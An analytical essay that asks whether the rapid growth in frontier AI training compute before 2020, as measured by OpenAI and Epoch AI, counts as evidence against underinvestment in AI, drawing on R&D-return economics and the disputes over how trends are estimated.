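# Growth in frontier training compute before 2020 as evidence against underinvestment in AI

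## The question and the measures it uses

Developers train a modern AI system by having a computer work through many examples and adjust the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs improve. This process is all arithmetic, and during the 2010s the amount of arithmetic in the largest training runs grew far faster than computer chips improved. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis first published by the AI company OpenAI in 2018, estimated that this amount had grown roughly tenfold each year since 2012.

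Tenfold annual growth in frontier training compute could reflect either heavy investment or neglect, because the series starts from a small base. It begins with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that its developers trained in under a week on two video-game graphics cards costing about $500 each. Laboratories and investors may have noticed what computation could do and put money into it as fast as was sensible, or they may have been spending so little that ten times as much was still very little. The argument that fast growth rules out neglect relies on the first explanation, and the reply to it relies on the second.

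Whether AI was underfunded before 2020 affects how to explain the rapid progress that followed. If it was, part of that progress was a one-time gain from catching up. If it wasn't, competitors had already made the easy gains, and the later progress needs another explanation.

### Training compute and its units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

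OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 10^20.

AlexNet shows how analysts estimate training compute when a paper gives no total. One method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each capable of at most 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that training achieved 33% of that speed. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The other method counts the operations the model requires. Training made 90 passes over 1.2 million images, and the forward pass took 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. That total is multiplied by two because each multiply-add is two operations, and by three because training also includes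 a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The result is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

Many estimates are much less precise than this. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for models since 2012. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models, the "confident" records are accurate to within a factor of 3, the "likely" ones to within 10 and the "speculative" ones to within about 30. These errors matter less when compute is growing quickly, because they correspond to less time. An error of a factor of three moves a point by about five months if compute doubles every 3.4 months, and by about sixteen months if it doubles every 9.9 months.

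The count covers the compute used to train one model. OpenAI chose this measure over the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre because it seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Epoch AI's count includes the main training phase and any fine-tuning (shorter, later training for a particular purpose). The count normally excludes experiments, failed attempts and the daily running of finished models. However, for Neural Architecture Search, a method in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design, OpenAI counted all 12,800 candidates.

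An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP is three orders of magnitude. A frontier model is one of the largest models by training compute at the time of its release. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) counts the ten largest, a change from the institute's earlier practice. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its database also uses ten, although the guide to the database's fields says five. The choice of cut-off matters little, since growth rates stayed fairly stable when Epoch varied it between one and twenty models. The use of rank matters more, because the compute needed to qualify rises as models grow, and a model could be at the frontier in the early 2010s even if nobody had spent much on it.

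### Doubling times and yearly growth

Researchers usually report growth in compute as a doubling time, the number of months a quantity takes to double. If that number is d, the quantity doubles 12/d times in a year, and its yearly growth factor is

g = 2^(12/d)

A doubling time of 3.4 months means 12/3.4 = 3.53 doublings a year, so compute grows by a factor of 2^3.53, or about 11.5, each year. OpenAI rounds this to a "factor of 10". An annual growth factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12/log₂(g) months and to growth of log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude a year.

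Four doubling times come up often in the debate. One is OpenAI's, and the other three are from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* collected training compute for more than 100 milestone systems and fitted separate trends to different periods and model sizes.

| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over five years |
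|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | Compute-heavy results, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5 times | 1.06 | about 205,000 times |
| 5.7 months | Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 4.3 times | 0.63 | about 1,500 times |
| 9.9 months | Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2.3 times | 0.37 | about 67 times |
| 21.3 months | All models, 1952 to 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 0.17 | about 7 times |

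Small differences in doubling time become large differences in growth. Over five years, a series that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 140 times as much as one that doubles every 5.7 months. The same is true of the uncertainty in an estimate. The 9.9-month figure is based on 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 7.7 to 17.1 months around it, which is equivalent to growth of 2.9 to 1.6 times a year.

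The late-2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is slower than the growth OpenAI found for 2012 to 2018, but the newer models cost far more to train. By 2025 Epoch AI put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars each, whereas the model at the start of OpenAI's series was trained on two graphics cards.

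The level of spending is how much people spend at a given time, and growth is how fast that amount rises. A doubling time measures only growth. Rises from $1,000 to $10,000 and from $100 million to $1 billion are both tenfold, and charts in this literature usually use a logarithmic scale, which shows them as steps of equal height.

### Underinvestment as a matter of returns

Economists who study research spending have a test for underinvestment that doesn't use growth rates. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) describes a version in which the economy moves one unit of output from consumption to research this year. The new ideas raise output next year. That year, the economy also cuts research by just enough to return the stock of ideas to its original path, and consumes the savings. The extra consumption next year, minus the unit given up, is the social rate of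 return to research. Spending is at the right level when this return equals the real interest rate. If the return is higher, the economy invests too little.

In their model the main part of the return falls in proportion as research takes a larger share of output, so a gap in returns converts directly into a gap in spending:

ideal spending / actual spending = R / (r − (1 − λ)g)

R is the return to research as statistical studies usually estimate it, r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of output, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The denominator can never exceed r, so R/r gives a lower bound on the ratio of ideal to actual research spending. Jones and Williams took 28 to 30% for R, near the bottom of the published estimates, and 7% for r, the long-run real return on the stock market. The bound is then about 4, so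 the United States should have spent at least four times what it did. The version published a year later, Jones and Williams (1998), makes a weaker claim, putting the ideal at "at least two to four times actual investment".

For the question about AI, a footnote in the working paper matters more than the headline result. The derivation assumes that an economy that spends too little on research and one that spends the right amount grow at the same steady rate. Research takes a constant share of output in each, so their research budgets also grow at the same rate, even though one is always perhaps a quarter of what it should be. Growth rates alone therefore can't distinguish the two economies. This describes the model's long-run path, and AI in the 2010s was nowhere near a steady path, so the result can't be treated as a finding about AI. The factor of four doesn't carry over either, because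 Jones and Williams studied the applied research of profit-seeking firms across a whole economy. The test of what one more dollar would have returned does apply to AI.

How fast spending grows has little to do with whether a field is underfunded, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field's ideal budget is $100 million, the level at which the next dollar returns exactly one dollar after allowing for interest. Suppose also that the return on the next dollar is inversely proportional to the budget. Spending starts at $10,000 and grows tenfold a year.

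| Year | Budget | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1 million | $100 |
| 3 | $10 million | $10 |
| 4 | $100 million | $1 |
| 5 | $1 billion | $0.10 |

The field's spending grows tenfold every year, but it has too little money through year 3, the right amount in year 4, and ten times too much in year 5. A neighbouring field that has spent its ideal budget of $5 million every year for a decade shows no growth and no underinvestment. The ideal budget can also change. If cheaper chips and better methods raised it tenfold a year, the first field would stay at one ten-thousandth of its ideal indefinitely, even though its spending grew as fast as before.

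### Three senses of underinvestment

The example assumes the ideal budget is known. Nobody knew the ideal budget for AI before 2020, and the figure depends on when it is calculated and whose gains are counted. People who say AI was underfunded can therefore mean three different things.

People who say that AI received too little investment may mean that spending was too low given what was known at the time. For example, a laboratory in 2014 might have considered a $1 million training run with a one-in-twenty chance of producing something worth $10 million. The run's expected value would have been $500,000, less than its cost, so declining would have been sensible. If the evidence at the time had pointed to a one-in-five chance, the expected value would have been $2 million and declining would have been a mistake, even if the run would have failed.

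Underinvestment may also mean that spending was too low given what people know now. If the run would have worked, the laboratory passed up $9 million, however good its reasons were. The later success of large models is evidence for underinvestment in this sense. Showing that people misjudged the investment at the time also requires some sign that the returns were visible in advance.

Spending could also have been right for the investor but too low for society. Say a run that costs $1 million is certain to produce $3 million of benefits, but the laboratory publishes its methods, others copy them, and it keeps only $600,000. The laboratory is right to refuse, but society as a whole loses a net gain of $2 million. The Jones and Williams return is a social return. As Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) write in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, social returns "can be greater or less than the private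 returns to individual firms". They can be less because rival laboratories may duplicate each other's work, or earn money from a product that mostly displaces an older one, so that part of the private gain is no gain to society.

The evidence suggests that, on average, the social return to research is higher than the private return. In a 2010 version of the same survey, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen found that private returns to research were somewhat higher than returns on ordinary capital. Social returns were higher still, though they varied and were often measured imprecisely. Benjamin Jones and Summers estimate that, even on conservative assumptions, the social benefits of innovation are many times its cost. These are averages over innovation in general, and the return on a large training run could be well above or below them.

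Fast growth is stronger evidence against some of the three kinds of underinvestment than others. It is some evidence against a failure to see the returns at the time, because people who multiply their spending by ten in a year have evidently seen some prospect of returns, although they may still be spending far less than the ideal. It is weaker evidence against a shortfall judged in hindsight, since the ideal may turn out to be far above anything they had in mind. It is hardly any evidence against a social shortfall, because a company can invest as fast as its own returns justify without counting the returns to everyone else.

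## OpenAI's finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from *AI and compute*, an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on 16 May 2018. They estimated the training compute of 15 systems, plotted the estimates against time on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

They also compared AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017, and found that compute had grown more than 300,000-fold. This agrees with the 3.4-month doubling time, because a 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months at that rate. AlexNet won its image-recognition contest in September 2012, 61 months before AlphaGo Zero and 63 months before its successor AlphaZero, the last system in the series. Doubling every two years would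 have multiplied compute by only six or seven over the same period.

The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and put Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, at one doubling every 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold rise. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves this wording. The chart caption that AI Impacts copied already gave the fitted value as 3.43 months, so the later change to 3.4 only corrected the rounding. OpenAI also changed the Moore's law figure to two years. Writers who relied on the first version still cite 3.5 months.

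### The systems and the estimates

Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Five were image-recognition networks, including AlexNet, and four played games. The others were two translation systems, a speech recogniser, the Neural Architecture Search project, and two studies of how to train and inspect image networks.

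For most systems, OpenAI counted the operations in the model, and for the rest it estimated compute from the hardware and training time. Based on its own experience, it usually assumed that graphics chips (GPUs) ran at 33% of their top speed, as it did for AlexNet. For ordinary processors it assumed 17%. It used both methods where it could, including for AlexNet, and in most cases it also checked with the people who had built the system.

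| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips and time (petaflop/s-days) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 2 GPUs for 5.5 days |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 8 GPUs for 10 days |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 4 GPUs for 15 days |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 16 GPUs for 5 days |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 800 GPUs for 28 days |

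The largest gap between the methods is a factor of 1.4, within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for. The estimate for Google's Neural Machine Translation system is much less certain. Its hardware and training time imply about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but the version Google deployed used 100 to 1,000 times more data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it took 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez used the geometric mean of that range, about 32, to arrive at 79 petaflop/s-days.

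Even with large errors at both ends of the series, growth would still be far faster than Moore's law. If the 2012 estimate were three times too low and the 2017 estimate three times too high, the true rise would be about 33,000-fold, or a doubling every 4.1 months. If both errors ran the other way, compute would have doubled every 2.9 months.

### Limits on the size of training runs

OpenAI split the period into four phases and identified what limited the size of training runs in each. These limits matter because forgoing a larger run was underinvestment only if the run was possible and would have been useful.

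Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning, which made results on AlexNet's scale difficult. The technology was available, so the obstacle seems to have been habit. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2005 paper that explained the value of GPUs for large models, image networks trained on GPUs by 2006, and a 2009 network with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

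From 2012 to 2014, few groups had the infrastructure to train one model on many GPUs, so most results used only one to eight. Their training compute totaled 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. Money and engineering time could have raised this limit.

From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were faster than earlier ones, and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. The best-equipped groups had access to many chips by then, but OpenAI reports that larger runs had "limited value" because of diminishing returns on data parallelism. Data parallelism, the usual way of spreading training over several chips, gives each chip a copy of the model and a share of each batch of examples. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change to reduce errors on its share. The system then averages these changes, updates the parameters once, and starts on the next batch.

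More chips allow larger batches, which give a more reliable average. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a batch four times as large halves the error. While the average is unreliable, reducing the error improves each adjustment, so training needs fewer of them. Once the average is accurate, further examples take just as much computation to process but barely change the adjustment. Training still has to make its adjustments one after another, so the extra chips save little time.

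*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (December 2018) found a way to predict the largest useful batch size from the "gradient noise scale", which roughly measures how much the right adjustment to the model varies between individual examples. Across a range of tasks, the prediction was accurate to within about an order of magnitude. The noise scale rose during training, and the paper's theory implies that it should be higher for more complex tasks but depend little on model size. The limit of 2014 to 2016 was therefore partly a result of the tasks researchers had chosen.

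If OpenAI's account is right, a laboratory that used ten times as many chips for a typical training run in 2015 would have gained much less than ten times the benefit. That is a reason to think small training runs were sensible given the methods of the time. It is weaker evidence about whether laboratories should have spent more on finding better methods, and researchers found several within about two years.

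In 2016 and 2017 some researchers learned to train with very large batches. Others used methods that split into separate jobs, such as architecture search, where the candidate networks can train side by side. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which a program searches ahead for better moves than its network would first choose, and the network then learns to choose those moves. The program does this in practice games, which many chips can play at once. Specialised processors, such as Google's TPUs, and faster connections between chips also helped. OpenAI said these advances had greatly raised the limits on parallel training "at least for some applications", and thought many other applications could already use compute on AlphaGo Zero's scale.

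### Why compute grew

OpenAI attributed part of the growth to hardware that performed more operations per second for a given price. It gave more weight to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

The estimates for individual systems support that ranking. Based on chips and training time, Neural Architecture Search used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. It ran on 400 times as many chips, each about 2.7 times as fast, for about five times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for roughly 70% of the increase, longer training for 19% and faster chips for 11%. The compute estimates don't include chip prices, which are needed to work out how much of the increase came from higher spending.

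Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), a news report published the day after OpenAI's post, reversed the post's ranking of causes and credited the growth largely to hardware development. The difference matters because better hardware would have raised compute even on flat budgets, while using hundreds of times more chips required a decision to commit more resources.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the deep-learning organisation fast.ai, called the interpretation "totally backwards" in a comment Synced collected. He argued that researchers use whatever machines they can get, so the chart only recorded the growing resources available to them. If he was right, compute would have risen whether or not larger runs were worth the money, and the growth would be poor evidence that anyone had weighed the returns. But availability can't be the whole explanation if weak methods held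 back large runs between 2014 and 2016.

### The years before 2012

In 2019 OpenAI added an analysis of about ten older systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that pace, the growth between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have taken 36 years instead of five.

OpenAI also reported in the addendum that AI winters, periods when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed, had little effect on the compute used for training. This is weak evidence that investment held steady. The analysis covered systems that learn from data and left out expert systems, which apply rules written by people. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that expert systems attracted substantial investment in those decades. The older estimates are also too rough to reveal a winter. If growth had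 stopped for five years, compute would have ended up about 5.7 times lower than otherwise, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

The older trend is better evidence of how much was being spent when the boom began. If the compute a dollar could buy also doubled about every two years, the budget for a leading training run barely grew in half a century. OpenAI thought the slow growth probably reflected both limits on how much compute researchers could use and their willingness to pay for larger experiments. It warned against drawing a strong conclusion from the data alone.

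### Weaknesses in the trend

The trend line rests on only fifteen systems, so a single unusual one can move it. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, used about 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, roughly 1/200 as much as AlexNet, although the selection rule called for results that used a lot of compute for their time. Such a low point near the start of the series makes the fitted line steeper. Sevilla and colleagues later fitted a trend to 31 systems from the same period and got a similar doubling time of 3.7 months, but with a 95% range of 2.8 to 6.2 months, or growth of about 20 to 4 times a year.

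The selection rule also means the trend describes a few unusually large projects. OpenAI listed several important results that used little compute, but left them out of the calculation. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later large language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than VGG used about three years earlier. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, about 21,000 times as much as the transformer paper in the same year. Someone choosing what to fund in 2017 could reasonably have concluded from these two projects that money was better spent on good ideas than on large training runs.

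The 300,000-fold figure depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used about 24 times as much compute as the translation system, the next largest with a published calculation. The growth rate depends on it less. From AlexNet to the translation system, which Google described in September 2016, compute rose about 13,600-fold in 48 months, doubling every 3.5 months. Without the rough 32-fold adjustment, the doubling time would be about 5.5 months. The estimated pace at the end of the series therefore depends on one company's Go programs and an informed guess about a translation system.

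### What OpenAI concluded

Amodei and Hernandez argued that compute had been a key part of AI progress, so if its growth continued, people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018 and start addressing safety and malicious use. They expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident" that it would stop in the short term. New chips were on the way, and researchers could combine several methods of parallel training. Companies could also train models on the many chips they used to run finished ones, if the economic incentive was strong enough.

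Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware. Carey calculated that the trend would become unaffordable for private companies after 3.5 to 4.5 years, even if one of them spent $20 billion on a single experiment, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year.

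Growth slowed much sooner. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. In their 2022 brief *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser argued that training costs were among the reasons the earlier rate couldn't last. Epoch AI has since estimated growth after 2018 at 4.2 times a year.

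Some readers drew the opposite lesson from OpenAI's data. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel observed that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, they had been overestimating what each increase in compute achieved. He noted that analysts in other fields usually treat rapidly rising research inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady. His argument matters here because whether AI was underinvested in depends on returns. It lowers the estimate of what extra compute achieved in the past, but it can't show that the next training run would have been worth less than it cost, since that also depends on the run's price and the value of the improvement.

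OpenAI did not claim that AI received enough investment. The closest it came was recommending, in the 2019 addendum, that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research because some of that research was becoming expensive. The post's case for further growth also relied on how little the largest runs cost. Their hardware cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, more than 100,000 times as much. Amodei and Hernandez concluded from this that "absolute limits remain far away", but did not estimate how much further growth would have been worthwhile.

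## Epoch's three eras of training compute and their later revision

OpenAI fitted its line to fifteen systems. By February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had collected 123 systems, dating back to 1952, and the larger sample let them fit separate lines to different periods and sizes of model. They concluded that training compute had passed through three eras. Their collection later grew into Epoch AI's database, and in 2024 Epoch used three times as much data to revise the account of the largest models.

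### The dataset and the fits

To enter the dataset, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for notability, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a notable setting. The group relied on its own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, because recent papers had not had time to collect citations. It called qualifying systems "milestone models". Where a paper did not report compute, the group estimated it with OpenAI's two methods.

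Each trend is a straight line through the logarithm of compute plotted against publication date:

log₁₀(C) = a + b·t

C is training compute in FLOP, t is time in years and b is growth in orders of magnitude a year.

The group used a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in each slope. They drew systems at random from the original sample, so that some appeared twice and others not at all. They then multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, because the two estimation methods could differ by about that much, and fitted the line again. The reported range covers the middle 95% of the slopes from 1,000 repetitions. It accounts for errors in the estimates and for chance in which systems the sample contains, but not for bias in the selection. Sevilla and colleagues warned that their selection favoured academic papers, work in English and models that people considered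 notable.

Epoch also dropped systems whose compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for their time. By its count, this removed five of the 123 systems, often from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. The rule guards against the kind of distortion that DQN caused in OpenAI's trend line.

### The three eras

In the Pre Deep Learning Era, from 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. That estimate is based on only 19 systems and has a range of 17.0 to 29.3 months. The Deep Learning Era began around 2010, and from then until 2022, compute for 72 "regular-scale" models doubled every 5.7 months, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0. The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015 with AlphaGo. Compute for the 16 "large-scale" models doubled every 9.9 months.

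The second and third eras overlap. Training compute for regular-scale models kept growing at nearly the same pace after 2015, doubling every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022. The Large-Scale Era is therefore a second trend, at a higher level of compute, that only a few expensive projects followed.

The exact start of the Deep Learning Era isn't clear from the data. Many people date it to AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, and the doubling time barely changes with the choice. One of their reasons was that between 2009 and early 2012, speech-recognition researchers came to expect major advances from deep learning. Four leading speech laboratories published this as their shared view in 2012. At least one field thus had evidence that deep learning worked before AlexNet won its contest, but not evidence of how large a training run was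 worth paying for.

### A jump in level followed by slower growth

In the Large-Scale Era, the training compute of the largest models grew more slowly than that of ordinary models, but from a much higher starting level. The biggest change in those years was the gap that opened between the two trends. Doubling times don't measure that gap, so on their own they make the era look like a time of restraint.

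Sevilla and colleagues describe the size of this gap inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that large-scale models need 10 to 100 times as much compute, but in the conclusion they write that the new trend starts two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) above the old one. Part of the difference may come from when the gap is measured. In their fits for 2016 to 2022, the regular-scale line starts at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and the large-scale line at 4 × 10^21, about 1,300 times higher, which is closer to the conclusion's range. By 2022 the lines had reached 2 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23, and the gap had shrunk to about 30 times, which is within the abstract's range.

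At the regular-scale pace, compute grows 100-fold in a little over three years and 1,300-fold in about five. The first large-scale projects therefore used roughly as much compute as an ordinary milestone model would use around 2020. Sevilla and colleagues presumed that large corporations could do this because they had larger training budgets. If so, the typical milestone model of 2015 used far less compute than a rich company could afford. It may still have used about as much as was worthwhile, since OpenAI thought the training methods of 2014 to 2016 limited the value of larger runs.

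### The disputed category of large-scale models

The size of the jump depends on which models count as large-scale. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them by eye from the chart. They then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce the choice, using a score for each model:

z = (log C − m) / s

Here m is the average log compute of systems published within two years of the model, and s is their standard deviation. From 2016, a model counted as large-scale if its score was at least 0.76.

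The threshold for labelling a model large-scale is low. If log compute followed a single bell curve, about 22% of models would exceed it. In the fits for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) did. The rule would have labelled about as many models large-scale even if no separate group existed, so their number is not evidence of one.

Stella Biderman, an AI researcher, made a similar objection under the name StellaAthena when the group announced the paper on the forum LessWrong. She found the distinction "rather suspicious" because the group seemed to have taken a handful of the most expensive models each year and given them a different label. She asked why the group had not given that label to Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformers, all large language models. She also thought that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to "wildly divergent conclusions".

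Jaime Sevilla, the paper's lead author, replied that suspicion was reasonable and that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". (He gave the threshold as 0.72, but the paper gives 0.76.) He agreed that more than a dozen models, including Turing NLG, GShard and Switch, could reasonably go on either side of the line. He still defended the category because he believed that companies had abruptly raised their training budgets for some flagship models around 2016, and that a single trend explained this jump less well.

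The group then added a test of other thresholds to the paper. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and lengthened their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues reported on the forum that the results were similar whichever threshold they chose. This answers the worry that the growth rate depends on a few borderline models, but it doesn't show whether large-scale models are a distinct category, because every version of the test starts by splitting the models into two groups.

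Record-setting models, which used more compute than any system before them, provide better evidence for the jump because identifying them takes no judgement about categories. The fitted line for records from 2009 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The line for 2016 to 2022 starts at 1 × 10^21 FLOP, even excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two exceptionally large Go programs from 2017. The jump is about 300-fold, within the range of two to three orders of magnitude. However, each line is based on fewer than ten models, and Sevilla and colleagues caution that outliers tend to dominate trends in records.

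Sevilla and colleagues had their own doubts about the large-scale category. In the paper they write that they "are not confident in the distinction", and in a later summary they call the three eras one of their "more speculative contributions". They also couldn't tell whether the large-scale models were a new kind of project or a continuation of the old trend. They suggested that media attention might have justified the cost of the game-playing systems, and that OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. But without inside knowledge, they couldn't say whether companies expected much larger economic returns from these models than from others. A test for underinvestment would need that information, which the compute data don't contain.

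### Why OpenAI found faster growth

Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. The two analyses mostly agree about the years they share, for which Sevilla and colleagues' larger dataset gives 3.7 months. They found that either their four additional years of data or their separation of large-scale models from the others was enough to explain the rest of the gap.

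| Sample | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All milestone models | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Regular-scale models | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Large-scale models | 3.0 months (from September 2015) | 8.7 months |

On one reading, training compute followed a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. On the other, a large-scale trend split off in late 2015, and OpenAI's line was so steep because it started with ordinary models and ended with large-scale ones.

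The size of the jump makes the second reading plausible. Doubling every 5.7 months would have multiplied compute by about 1,700 over the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but OpenAI measured a 300,000-fold rise. The remaining factor of about 180 is again between two and three orders of magnitude, so steady growth at the 5.7-month pace plus one jump of that size would produce OpenAI's total without any period of doubling every 3.4 months.

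The jump may have been a steep climb over about two years rather than a single step. Across the seven large-scale systems up to AlphaZero, training compute doubled every 3.0 months, or grew 16-fold a year. But seven systems, several of them versions of the same Go program, are too few to distinguish a step from a climb.

In their forum post, Sevilla and colleagues advised readers to double the timelines in any earlier analysis that relied on OpenAI's rate. That advice makes sense for forecasts that extended the 3.4-month trend. The larger dataset nearly reproduces OpenAI's result for 2012 to 2018, so the advice is not evidence that OpenAI overstated growth in that period.

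### Growth after 2017

Lyzhov noticed in 2021 that the largest training runs had almost stopped growing. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he added seven newer models to OpenAI's series and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Taken alone, the 1.5-fold rise from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 implies a doubling time of about four and a half years.

Sevilla and colleagues favoured the two-trend reading partly because it fitted this result better. If compute had doubled every 9.9 months after AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 would have used about nine times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 actually used about a sixth of that, but OpenAI's trend would have overestimated its compute by far more.

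AlphaGo Zero also makes the stall look worse than it was, because it used so much more compute than other models of its time that any comparison starting from it will show little growth for years afterwards. Across all milestone models, training compute kept doubling every 4.5 months after 2017. Growth slowed only among the most expensive projects, and the size of that slowdown depends on the weight given to two Go programs.

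Lohn, co-author of the 2022 brief on whether OpenAI's trend could last, selected models differently. In *Scaling AI* (2023), he took only the models in Epoch AI's data that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. He then compared a single straight line with a line that bends once, using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how well a line fits and penalises extra parameters. The bent line, with slower growth after the bend, scored 32 points better, and a difference of 5 to 10 points counts as strong evidence. His result is a check on the method but not on the data, because he used the same database.

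### The 2024 revision

In 2024 Epoch AI revisited the question with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. It replaced the 0.76 threshold with its top-ten definition of frontier models. Adding many small systems to the database can't push a model into the frontier group under this definition, because it doesn't compare a model with the average of its neighbours. Epoch AI's database now uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A model at the starting level of the Large-Scale Era would fall below that threshold.

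Under the new definition, frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% range of 4.9 to 5.7. Epoch's old definition gave 3.7-fold a year on the same data. Compounded over the whole period, the higher rate produces more than 150 times as much growth, so the definition of the frontier matters more than errors in individual compute estimates.

In the newer estimate, frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020, shortly after the release of GPT-3. This is three times the annual rate of the 2022 paper's large-scale trend, but the two results are compatible. At 6.9-fold a year, compute would have risen about 550-million-fold since the start of 2010. In the three-era account, it grew at the regular pace until September 2015, jumped by about 1,300 times, and then doubled every 9.9 months. That comes to about 270-million-fold, which is within the newer estimate's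 range of uncertainty. The accounts differ mainly in timing, since the three-era account has a sudden jump in the middle of the decade and the newer estimate spreads roughly the same growth over all ten years.

Epoch AI also tested whether the frontier trend had changed. It compared a single line with two lines that meet at a break and with two lines separated by a jump. Both two-line models fitted much better than the single line. Epoch's preferred estimate is that growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year (range 3.6 to 4.9) from about 2018, though the change could have come anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019.

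The preferred estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch considers them atypical because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. They were also released just before the break, so including their very high values would make growth look faster before it and slower after it.

| Model of the frontier trend | With AlphaGo Master and Zero | Without them |
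|---|---|---|
| One line, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold a year | 5.3-fold a year |
| Two lines that meet, growth after the break | 3.3-fold (break in January 2018) | 4.2-fold (break in January 2018) |
| Two lines with a jump, growth after the break | 4.4-fold (break in June 2018) | 4.8-fold (break in August 2018) |

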